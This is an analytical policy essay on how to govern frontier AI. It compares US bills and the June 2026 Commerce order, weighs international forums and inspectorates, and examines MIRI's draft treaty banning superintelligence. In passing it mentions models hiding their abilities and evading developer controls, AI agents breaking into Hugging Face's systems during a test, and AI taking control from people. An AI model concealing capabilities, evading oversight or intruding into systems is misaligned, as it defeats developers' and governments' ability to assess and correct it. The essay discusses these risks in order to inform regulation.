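Anthropic's draft also gives fewer grounds for blocking a model than the company's earlier proposals implied. The June framework named AI-accelerated AI development as one of four catastrophic risks. Under the October draft, a model can be blocked only if the danger comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Research that might lead to superintelligence would not in itself be a reason to stop a model, though Hashim credits the draft with other provisions on automated AI research and with better rules on company security than the House bill has.

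The word "imminent" is a problem in both texts. It fits a model that is helping someone make a pathogen this week. But it fits poorly when a model hides its abilities, or when a series of models each design a slightly less controllable successor, because no single day looks like an emergency. The House bill loosens the test by defining an imminent risk as a "present or impending" one. That could include a present risk of a disaster years away, though a court might not read it that broadly.

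Licensing before release would avoid the argument about imminence by moving the burden of proof from the government to the developer, who would have to show that the model was safe. This is the main attraction of the aviation model. But aviation regulators can draw on a century of crashes and well-understood physics, and METR's review suggests that AI evaluators have nothing comparable. A licensing agency today would have to refuse nearly every powerful model or approve models on evidence it knew to be thin. It would also need power over training and internal use, because a licence to sell would not cover a model that the developer never sold.

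Amodei has since gone somewhat further than the October draft. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for legislation in November. They cover risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators who work inside a company with employee-like access, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing the frontier as a whole, as listed in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The speed limit would address the danger that the draft's grounds for blocking a model leave out.

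### The order of June 2026

The US government has already stopped a frontier model without any of these laws. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to suspend access to two new models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Anthropic shut off both models for all customers to make sure it complied.

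The order relied on export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology abroad and also treat showing it to a foreigner inside the country as an export. A company that serves the general public cannot easily sort its users by nationality, so the restriction on foreigners led to a shutdown for all users.

Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, withdrew the export controls after 18 days in a letter of 30 June, as Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports. The government had not published the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reports that it was unclear why officials had changed their minds. By early July, OpenAI had agreed to release its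 next models first to government-approved partners.

The state can act very fast, but it does not have to explain itself, and outsiders cannot tell whether it was right. Export controls are also a crude tool because they restrict who may use a model regardless of whether it is safe. A developer could in principle have kept using a dangerous model internally if all its staff were American.

EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026) quotes Anthropic's response that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic's October draft seems to respond to the events of June. Mowshowitz, whom Hashim quotes, thinks Anthropic worries more about the government enforcing rules against Anthropic than about whether it can enforce them against everyone. That is probably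 fair, but Anthropic's fear is also reasonable, because an official who can halt a model on undisclosed grounds can also use the threat to extract favours.

Both texts would make it harder to issue another order like June's. Anthropic's draft would bar any agency or official from suspending a model outside the court process. Under the House bill, anyone in the federal government, including the president, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only by emergency order. Officials could avoid that limit by giving another reason, such as foreign espionage. A court would then have to work out the real reason for the order, which might come with no public explanation, as June's did.

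### Overriding state laws

States acted before Congress did, with SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. The FRONTIER Act would preempt some state law, meaning it would stop states from placing new obligations on developers for disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. States could still protect children, enforce civil rights and consumer law, and set rules for their own use of AI.

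Obernolte argues for the override on the grounds that developers need one set of rules instead of a patchwork. The argument against it is that a weak federal law could replace stronger state laws and stay in place for years. The June discussion draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but judged it worse than nothing as written because it overrode so much. The July bill limits the override to the three areas but gives it no expiry date.

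Anthropic's draft would also keep state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin believes this would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe, so only a new act of Congress could tighten the rules. Nat Purser of AVERI, an AI auditing institute, argued that anyone who overrides state safety laws should at least create a federal regime that can change over time. The draft's rigidity is its most serious flaw, given how fast Anthropic itself says AI is moving. The House bill allows regular updates, except, oddly, to its one-way thresholds.

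After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He suggested that later proposals would deal with some of the other objections.

### Where the bills stand

Congress had passed none of these plans by early December 2026. House committees approved eleven AI bills over the summer, but none had reached a full House vote by 17 September (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In the Senate, negotiators drafted a bill that would impose a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state laws (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Their talks had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Two other senators, Josh Hawley and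 Richard Blumenthal, were pressing for a vote on their own bill.

Most Americans support safety rules for AI, but several proposals for them have not become law. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% of Americans wanted the country to set safety guardrails for AI, and describes AI bills still waiting in committee while members prepare for the Congress that convenes in January. Bills that have not passed by then, including the FRONTIER Act, will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Anthropic's text was a discussion draft when it leaked, and OpenAI's blueprint is a set of recommendations that a legislator would first have to turn into a bill.

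## An international standards forum or inspectorate

None of the American bills would bind a laboratory in China or France, so a laboratory there could keep developing the kind of model that the Secretary of Commerce had stopped in the United States. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all called for an international body to close this gap, but their proposals range from a forum where governments agree on tests to an authority that inspects laboratories.

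### What an international body could do

The Institute for Law and AI collected 49 proposals for new institutions in a literature review, *International AI Institutions*, and sorted them by function.

| Function | Existing example | A version proposed for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Establish what scientists agree on | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | A panel that tracks and forecasts AI progress |
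| Build political agreement | G7 and G20 | A forum in a neutral country that issues non-binding standards |
| Coordinate national rules | International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) | A body that certifies each country's regulation of AI |
| Enforce limits | International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) | An agency that inspects large data centres |
| Respond to emergencies | Financial Stability Board (FSB) | A board that could block uploads of very dangerous models |
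| Do research jointly | CERN, the European particle physics laboratory | One secure facility with a monopoly on the most advanced AI |
| Spread the benefits | Gavi, which supplies vaccines to poorer countries | A pooled fund that buys or builds AI for countries without it |

A standards forum for AI would build political agreement and coordinate national rules, while an inspectorate would enforce limits. One body can do several such jobs. The IAEA writes nuclear standards, inspects nuclear facilities, passes on early warnings of accidents, and keeps a reserve of reactor fuel for countries that lose their supplier.

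A scientific panel is the easiest to set up because it takes no power away from anyone. Even so, critics cited in the review doubt that one for AI could match the IPCC, which built on almost two decades of earlier international assessments. Researchers who study digital technology also often cannot get the data they need. Forums that admit everyone tend to agree slowly, and only on the least that every member can accept. Enforcement is harder still because governments have to let outsiders in.

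### The nuclear model

People who want an "IAEA for AI" are usually thinking of the agency's safeguards, its system for checking that countries do not turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. A country that has renounced nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty signs an agreement with the agency and declares all its nuclear material and where it is held. Inspectors visit, weigh and sample the material, install cameras and seals, and compare what they find with the declaration. The agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, so if a plant declared 500 kilograms and can account for only 490, the agency will ask for an explanation. If the explanation is inadequate, the agency's 35-member board can find the country in breach and report it to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions.

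Countries accept nuclear safeguards partly because the main suppliers of reactors and fuel generally sell only to countries that do. They also get some assurance about their neighbours, and they want to avoid sanctions.

Nuclear safeguards work because plutonium and enriched uranium are scarce, hard to make and possible to count. Anyone who holds a model's weights can copy them, so no inspector could keep count of the copies. Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to nuclear material, so most inspection plans focus on chips and data centres.

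An AI inspectorate would also have to judge whether the models themselves are safe, whereas safeguards inspectors look for missing material and do not judge the safety of a reactor. METR's experience at Anthropic suggests that nobody can yet judge a model's safety with confidence. The IAEA does have safety standards, but they are mostly advisory, and its safety reviewers come when a country invites them. Stewart, a critic in the review, thinks the agency's advisory missions are a better precedent than its safeguards. On these missions, outside experts assess how well prepared a country's own regulators are.

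The treaty also lets the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France keep their nuclear weapons and choose which civilian sites to open to inspectors. An AI inspectorate with the same exemptions would leave out the United States and China, where inspection matters most. Each can also veto any Security Council measure, so reporting either one to the Council would achieve little.

The IAEA's powers also took a long time to develop. The review traces them from the agency's founding in 1957, through its first safeguards document in 1961 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, to the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gave inspectors wider access after they had missed a secret weapons programme in Iraq. Even a correct finding may not stop a country from developing nuclear weapons. The agency's board reported North Korea to the Security Council in 1993, but North Korea tested a bomb in 2006.

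### Aircraft and banks

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member countries, sets minimum standards for things like pilot licences and aircraft maintenance, but it has no inspectors who can ground a plane. Each country writes the standards into its own law and enforces them, or tells ICAO where it departs from them. ICAO then audits the national regulators. The 1944 Chicago Convention gives countries a strong reason to comply, because it requires other members to recognise their certificates only if those certificates meet the minimum standards. Airlines can therefore lose routes if their country's oversight is poor. In May 2021, the US aviation regulator judged Mexico's oversight inadequate and barred Mexican airlines from adding flights to the United States until September 2023.

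The review describes a plan by Trager and colleagues to apply much the same method to AI. An international organisation would certify countries, and its members would put up trade barriers against any country that failed certification or used AI from an uncertified country. National regulators would inspect companies, so the companies would not have to show their secrets to foreigners.

The threat works in aviation because an aircraft has to land somewhere. A company can serve a model over the internet from almost anywhere, and anyone can download an open-weight model. Governments could still block payments to a foreign developer or forbid local firms to use its models. That would put some pressure on a company that wants customers, but none on a laboratory that kept its most powerful model for its own research.

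The Financial Stability Board has even less formal power than ICAO and is not based on a treaty. The G20, a group of large economies that includes China, set it up in 2009 after the financial crisis to bring together finance ministries, central banks and regulators. Its members agree on standards, review each other's progress and publish the results, and national regulators enforce the standards on their own banks. A country that lags looks risky to investors and to the foreign regulators who decide whether its banks may operate abroad.

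The board is the quickest of the three to copy because it needs no treaty. But it coordinates regulators that already have power over banks, and the United States has no regulator with similar power over AI developers. There is also no figure for the safety of an AI model comparable to the capital requirements that bank regulators can agree on. Under the international rules known as Basel III, for example, a bank with $100 billion in assets, weighted for risk, must hold at least $4.5 billion in shareholders' capital.

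### What the companies have asked for

OpenAI started with the most demanding version in *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), where Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, wrote that the world would probably need "something like an IAEA" for superintelligence. An international authority would oversee any project above a threshold of capability or computing power. It could inspect systems, require audits, test compliance with safety standards and restrict how widely a developer released a model. Projects below the threshold would need no licence or audit. The authority would deal with existential risk, and individual countries would decide questions such as what an AI may say.

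The three men thought companies could adopt parts of this voluntarily, and individual countries could then make it law, before an international agency existed. They also suggested that the world might agree to limit the yearly growth of frontier capability.

Altman repeated the comparison at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, saying that the world might need something like the IAEA and that it must be able to respond rapidly, according to Outlook India's *AI Impact Summit 2026* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that on 13 May, hours before President Trump met Xi Jinping, Lehane said OpenAI would support a US-led global body with China as a member.

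In June, both leading developers said the world should be able to slow AI down. In *Built for broad benefit*, OpenAI's Sam Altman and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wanted an international organisation that would make coordinated action possible, "including slowing frontier development when needed" (Altman and Pachocki, 2026). The same memo lists building an automated AI researcher as OpenAI's first goal. OpenAI reasons that people will need AI's help to make AI safe, but an automated researcher would also speed up the development that the international organisation might have to slow.

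Four days earlier, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. Anthropic said it expected to join a slowdown or pause if other developers near the frontier did so in a way that outsiders could verify. While nobody can verify a pause, this promise does not require Anthropic to slow down. In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, said he did not think Anthropic's statement was "a genuine call to slow down".

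Whether or not it was sincere, Anthropic was more precise than OpenAI about what a pause requires. Well-resourced laboratories in several countries would have to stop under the same conditions, and someone would have to specify what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides. The trigger alone could be hard to agree on. If the rule were that everyone slows down once AI has doubled the pace of research, METR's estimates for Anthropic would fall well below or well above that threshold, depending on the method.

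A standards forum could help here even without inspectors, because governments could use it to agree on one method before anyone needed the result. OpenAI moved in this direction in September. Lehane called for compatible international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop, and OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* proposed common measurements and common procedures for reporting incidents.

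### The lunch at Évian

On 17 June 2026, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis joined a working lunch at the G7 summit in Évian, France, with the G7 leaders and guests from countries including India, Brazil and Kenya. Axios' *New global order* reports what the three men said behind closed doors. Altman asked the leaders for "an international forum for discussion" that would set accepted standards for testing and provide impartial analysis of risks. Hassabis wanted a standards body led by the United States, working closely with other democracies. Amodei urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter".

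Mark Carney, the Canadian prime minister, compared the proposed forum to the Financial Stability Board, which he chaired from 2011 to 2018, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). Lehane told reporters afterwards that countries and companies were "coalescing" around the idea, and that common standards could help countries keep their access to frontier models. The leaders had good reason to worry, because the Commerce Department had cut off foreigners' access to Anthropic's newest models five days earlier.

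In an opinion article in the Financial Times on 1 July, Altman proposed a US-led forum of government representatives, independent experts and others that would set standards, analyse risks and make the technology available to "nations and companies that participate and follow the rules". SiliconANGLE reports that he cited aviation, finance and the IAEA as models. But the three functions he listed do not include inspection, the first power OpenAI listed in 2023. The change probably reflects what he thought Washington might accept.

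Unlike the Financial Stability Board, the forum has a reward it can withhold, which is access to the best American models. The value of that access depends on how far the best open-weight models lag behind. A country that breaks the rules and is cut off loses much more if the lag is two years than if it is three months, when it can wait for open-weight models to catch up. Lehane himself expects open models to approach today's frontier and become widely available.

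The larger weakness is that the threat of losing access puts pressure on countries that only buy AI, but not on American developers, which already have their own models. Altman said the forum could act as a governance mechanism over the laboratories and protect against unsafe racing. To do that, it would need a way to restrain a company that broke the rules, which in practice means US law. The June order also showed that Washington can withdraw access from allies that have broken no rule, so a promise of access would have to bind the US government as well.

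### Making standards enforceable

*G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026), a Brookings Institution commentary published the same day as Altman's article, recommends two changes to the companies' offer. Governments and civil society should help write the standards, and the standards must be enforceable, because a rule that companies may ignore is "only a suggestion, not a standard". On this view, purely technical standards would solve the companies' problem of differing national rules, while governments would only appear to act.

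The commentary relies on two precedents from finance. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. It assesses countries and publishes a list of those with poor controls, and banks elsewhere then treat customers from those countries as high risk or refuse them. The other is the Basel Committee, which wrote the Basel III rules after the 2008 crisis. (The committee dates from 1974, although Brookings says G7 leaders created it after the crisis.) Neither body has a treaty or police powers. Their standards have force because national regulators apply them and because banks need to do business with foreign banks. A forum for AI could therefore set enforceable standards without being an inspectorate.

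The precedents are less helpful against a dominant country. If the United States closed its market to a Chinese or French developer, the developer would suffer most. But if European governments banned the leading American models, their own hospitals and companies would lose the best tools available, and the governments would face pressure to grant exceptions. They still have some leverage, because developers want European customers and often find it cheaper to follow the strictest large market's rules everywhere. In his *Statement* (2026), Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group and think tank, calls on all governments to use that leverage now by shutting out companies that fail basic safety requirements, which they could do without waiting for a forum.

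Brookings also wants the standards to cover more than safety, including fair access to computing power and open connections for outside software developers. Those may be good rules, but they would give companies and governments much more to disagree about. OpenAI's 2023 proposal limited the international body's authority to existential risk, and if time is short, that narrower scope has a better chance of being agreed on.

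### A club of democracies or a body with China

OpenAI's position on China seemed to change within five weeks. In May, Lehane supported a body that would include China. After the lunch at Évian, he described a forum for "the different democratic countries", and in July he wrote of a global approach built on democratic values.

A club has practical advantages. According to the review, small groups with similar aims often set policy faster than universal ones. Members would also worry less about sharing sensitive material. For example, a test of whether a model can help make a biological weapon may itself contain information that governments do not want a rival to see.

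But a club of democracies cannot do much about the race between the United States and China, which is a main reason for having an international body. A slowdown among democracies alone could let the least cautious developers catch up, as Anthropic warns. The bodies Altman cites as models include rival states. The United States and the Soviet Union both belonged to the IAEA from the start, and China is a member of the IAEA, ICAO and the Financial Stability Board.

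A club could admit more countries later, as the Financial Action Task Force did, but that body began with sixteen members and took eighteen years to admit China, in 2007. It might be quicker to separate technical questions from political ones. Von Ingersleben, whose research the review cites, found that American and Chinese experts readily work together on technical AI standards, while their governments are much less willing to cooperate on ethical ones. The two countries could therefore agree on how to measure a dangerous capability well before they agree on how to respond to it.

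China has objected to the idea of a club. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, warned in September against forming a "petty us-vs.-them clique" and forcing other countries to take sides, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). He urged countries to promote open-source models, which would make them less dependent on American companies.

### The United Nations and the position in December

In 2025 the United Nations General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose forty experts assess the evidence without recommending policies, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a forum for governments and others. Neither body can set binding rules or inspect a laboratory, and the UN has not set up a regulator.

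The panel had its largest audience so far during the General Assembly's opening week in September 2026. It warned on 21 September that existing safeguards were "unravelling". That summer, AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test run by OpenAI. Also on 21 September, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. Secretary-General António Guterres called for "responsible pacing" of AI the next day, while Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it, as Aguirre recounts.

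France then convened a Security Council meeting on 23 September, where Altman said "we could lose control of the future to AI". Amodei asked governments to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN panel, called the dangers "real and imminent", according to BNN Bloomberg's *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026).

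Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, replied that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure", ABC News reports. His position is a serious obstacle to every proposal for a US-led forum, which would have to begin without the United States. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that in July Hassabis had described the administration's response to his own plan as "very positive" and hoped to see a body at work "before year-end".

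His plan may have appealed more because it starts domestically. He proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation, funded by US brokers, that supervises them under a federal agency's oversight. Developers would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (Digital Journal, 2026) reports that the three companies were working on a version together by September. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) gives its reported name. FINRA has authority because the law requires most brokers to join. Unless Congress passes a similar law for AI, a developer could leave whenever the rules became inconvenient.

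No international forum of the kind discussed at Évian was operating by early December 2026. EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that the United States and eight partners agreed in November to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China. The accord creates a club of sorts, but it is meant to protect the partners' technology rather than restrain their developers. The Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026) reports that the White House said on 4 December that US developers had promised to set minimum standards for AI oversight by 31 January 2027 and to hire an outside auditor. Other countries would have no vote on those standards.

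The best opportunity for a wider forum may come in 2027, when Britain leads the G20. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, told the Security Council that Britain would use the year to seek a single set of global standards. The G20 includes the United States and China, and it created the Financial Stability Board. But it works by consensus, so the United States alone could block such standards.

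## A treaty against building superintelligence

A company that met an international forum's standards could still build superintelligence. Some researchers and campaigners want governments to forbid that. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban until there is broad scientific consensus that superintelligence can be built safely and strong public support for building it. The signatories were politically mixed. *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (Miotti, 2026) names former US national security adviser Susan Rice, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and former Joint Chiefs of Staff chairman Mike Mullen. Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, a group that campaigns for such a ban.

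Rice and Bannon could both sign partly because the statement is so brief. It sets no limit an inspector could check and names no body to enforce one. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, has tried to supply those details. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains fifteen draft articles for a coalition led by the United States and China.

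### What the agreement would forbid

A ban on superintelligence has to limit something that can be measured before superintelligence exists, and the MIRI agreement limits training compute. It bans any training run of more than 10²⁴ operations. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer needs permission and must accept monitoring. Runs below 10²² need no permission. MIRI's *Summary* adds a ceiling of 10²³ operations for post-training, which is further training of a model that already exists. Without this ceiling, developers could keep improving the powerful models they already have.

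These limits are low. The FRONTIER Act's rules start at 10²⁶ operations, a hundred times the level at which MIRI would ban training. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴, so training another model like it would be illegal, though people could keep using the existing one. Scher and colleagues chose low limits because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and they think a limit set too high could be fatal.

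Governments would also have to find every cluster of chips more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 AI chips and move it to a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at half their top speed, they would take about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so it is fairly safe to leave smaller clusters unmonitored. But sixteen H100s would pass 10²² operations in about two weeks, and compliance with the duty to report such a run would depend largely on the owner's honesty. Chip factories would have to accept monitoring or close.

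Limits on compute would not be enough by themselves, because algorithms keep improving. By one estimate, the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in just over four years a run of 10²⁴ operations could do what takes 10²⁶ today. If Cotra is right that algorithms are now improving two to three times as fast as that, it would take about two years at most.

The agreement would therefore restrict research too. The restrictions would cover more efficient AI chips, ways of spreading training across many small sites, and training methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Officials would review some of this work and prohibit the rest. Research on narrow uses, such as medical diagnosis or industrial automation, would stay legal.

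### One training run

Suppose South Korea has joined the treaty, and a company in Seoul wants to train a Korean-language assistant with 3 × 10²³ operations. This would take about two weeks on 512 H100s. The company must use a monitored site, because 512 chips is above the limit of sixteen.

Before a training run starts, the company reports its code, its data and the number of operations it expects to use to the Coalition Technical Body, the agreement's permanent staff. Officials read the data at the site so that no copies leave the building. They also check that the company is using only approved methods, since an unfamiliar algorithm would suggest someone had done forbidden research. American and Chinese inspectors on site must then both approve the run.

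That last step gives two foreign governments a veto over a Korean product, and either could use it for commercial reasons. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a separate and earlier text that shares its authors with the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is more favorable to applicants. It would count thirty days without a reply from the agency as approval, although the agency could give itself more time.

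During training, the technical body can ask for copies of the unfinished model. If tests show that the model has become unexpectedly good at AI research, for example, officials can pause the run. If the tests find nothing alarming, the company finishes its assistant and may spend up to 10²³ operations on post-training. However well that model behaves, the company cannot then train a successor with 2 × 10²⁴ operations unless the technical body authorises it as a specialised model, such as one for medicine.

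### Who would run it

An Executive Council would govern the agreement. At first its only members would be the United States and China, and it would act only when both agreed. The Council would appoint the technical body's director-general and could veto the body's decisions. The technical body would update the compute limits as the technology changed. In an emergency the director-general could change a limit alone, but keeping the change beyond thirty days would require the Council's approval. More fundamental amendments would also need the Council's consent, and members would review the whole agreement every three years.

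Scher and colleagues kept the Council small so that it could adapt the agreement quickly. The book's draft has a council of fifteen, with seats for all five permanent members of the UN Security Council, and it decides most matters by majority. The larger council would be slower, but the two members of Scher and colleagues' Council must agree, so either can block a decision. Their Council has to approve challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to a suspected site. Read literally, the agreement would let the United States veto a visit to an American laboratory that China suspected. China would then have to rely on its own intelligence services, as both countries are already expected to do under the agreement.

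Deadlock would also be dangerous if some restricted research continued despite the treaty. If training efficiency tripled every year for five years, the ban would have to start at about 4 × 10²¹ operations to be as strict as it is today. That is below the level at which developers now need permission, and either country could refuse to lower the threshold.

### Joining, leaving and refusing

The coalition would try to recruit every other country by offering access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. A member that wanted to leave would have to give twelve months' notice and spend that year helping the others make sure it could not build superintelligence afterwards. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, from which North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, requires only three months' notice. A longer notice period might restrain a small country, but it is hard to imagine the United States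 or China dismantling its own data centres before leaving.

Countries that refused to join would face export controls on AI chips and the equipment to make them. If there were credible evidence that a country was trying to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and visa bans, freeze assets or go to the Security Council. As a last resort, the agreement would authorise narrow cyber or military attacks on the facilities, even in countries that had never accepted it. Members would have to explain their actions publicly, limit harm to others and stop when the work on superintelligence stopped. MIRI argues that states already act against threats to their survival, and that an agreement would give them alternatives to war.

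The restrictions could last for decades. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting them once certain conditions are met, including years of proven success in alignment research.

### The argument for a ban

Miotti and the MIRI authors argue for a ban in much the same way:

1. Superintelligence could kill everyone or permanently take control away from people.
2. Nobody knows how to prevent that, and AI is advancing faster than research on controlling it.
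3. A company or country that stops alone only lets another get there first.
4. Governments can still stop everyone, because advanced AI needs scarce chips and huge data centres, but this may not last.
5. People would lose less by waiting than they risk by going ahead.

Much of the evidence for the danger is expert opinion. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at everything. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of gambling with people's lives. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

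Sceptics reply that these numbers are guesses. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks people who fear an AI takeover are projecting human behaviour onto machines. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* argued that progress had levelled off. Results from 2026 have refuted that argument, but LeCun's does not depend on the pace of progress.

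Demanding conclusive proof of the danger would be unreasonable, since only the catastrophe itself could provide it. But fear alone doesn't justify a ban with such large downsides. The best reason for the ban is that developers cannot reliably predict how their models will behave, which makes the danger plausible but doesn't establish whether the chance of catastrophe is 1%, 10% or 50%.

Some developers hope to use AI itself to do the alignment research, in which case a short pause might be enough. The MIRI paper argues that the first systems able to do this work might not be trustworthy, and that more capable ones would be more dangerous. But it concedes that even a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially. Its case for some pause is therefore stronger than its case for one lasting decades.

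According to estimates from 2025, if the United States alone stopped, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody else did, the next country might take a couple of years. The logic still holds as long as someone else is close behind.

Miotti argues that governments could stop everyone from building superintelligence because the chip supply chain is narrow. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced chips, using machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. Miotti also notes that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, even though people had similar doubts about non-proliferation. The comparison is less encouraging than it looks, because India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons after the Non-Proliferation Treaty was negotiated or without ever joining it. The world has survived the spread of nuclear weapons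 to these countries, but if Miotti is right about superintelligence, it might not survive a single failure to stop someone from building it.

A more recent problem is that AI may already be too capable for the rules in the MIRI agreement, which was written in 2025 to stop AI before it could automate AI research. MIRI admits that if models could already do a large part of that work, governments would have to control how people use them as well as how they train new ones, which would be much more intrusive. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI is already speeding up research considerably, so a treaty signed now would probably need stricter rules.

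### What people would give up

The agreement's proponents acknowledge that it would sacrifice useful AI, hurt industry and financial markets, and give up the United States' technological lead. Whether it is worthwhile depends on the size of the risk and the length of the delay. Suppose superintelligence would prevent half of the roughly 60 million deaths in the world each year. Each year of delay would then result in 30 million preventable deaths. A 10% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, so a delay that removed the whole risk would be worthwhile for up to about 27 years, or for under three years if the risk were 1%.

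People who also count the future generations that extinction would prevent will accept a much longer delay. So will people who think present methods would make disaster nearly certain, as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* argues. Someone who holds neither view could reasonably support a pause of a few years and oppose one of several decades.

The restrictions on research are harder to accept than those on chips. Scher and colleagues call such bans "normally a bad idea" but think this one would directly affect only thousands or tens of thousands of specialists. Governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. MIRI cites the American "born secret" doctrine as one precedent. Under that doctrine, information about nuclear weapons is secret from the moment anyone thinks of it. In 1979 the government used it to stop the magazine *The Progressive*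 from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material.

AI research would be harder to restrict than bomb design, because a method that trains a better medical model may also train a better general one. Officials would have to judge an idea by what it might lead to, and researchers would tend to avoid work close to what is banned. The paper aims for a narrow ban but acknowledges that it may have to be "somewhat broad within AI".

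They also recognise that an authoritarian government could abuse powers to centralise chips and watch researchers. They reply that without an agreement, perhaps one to ten people could end up controlling superintelligence. That comparison is fair only if someone manages to control it, which the authors think unlikely. The safeguards they suggest, such as narrow legal powers, transparency and oversight by several countries, are a stronger response.

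### Whether Washington and Beijing are willing

The MIRI researchers concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and the abstract in the 2026 proceedings of IASEAI, a conference on safe and ethical AI, repeats the point. *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026) describes an argument often heard in the United States, that America should slow down but can't unless China does, and China won't. If each government assumes the other won't slow down, neither has to find out whether that is true.

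MIRI thinks a crisis or near miss could change minds quickly. The break-in at Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 was an early test of this idea. In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026), Miotti urged governments not to wait for "another warning shot". Three days later, after a summit in Washington, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). MIRI's plan for reaching a treaty in stages includes secure channels between AI officials, so the agreement was a small step in the direction MIRI wants.

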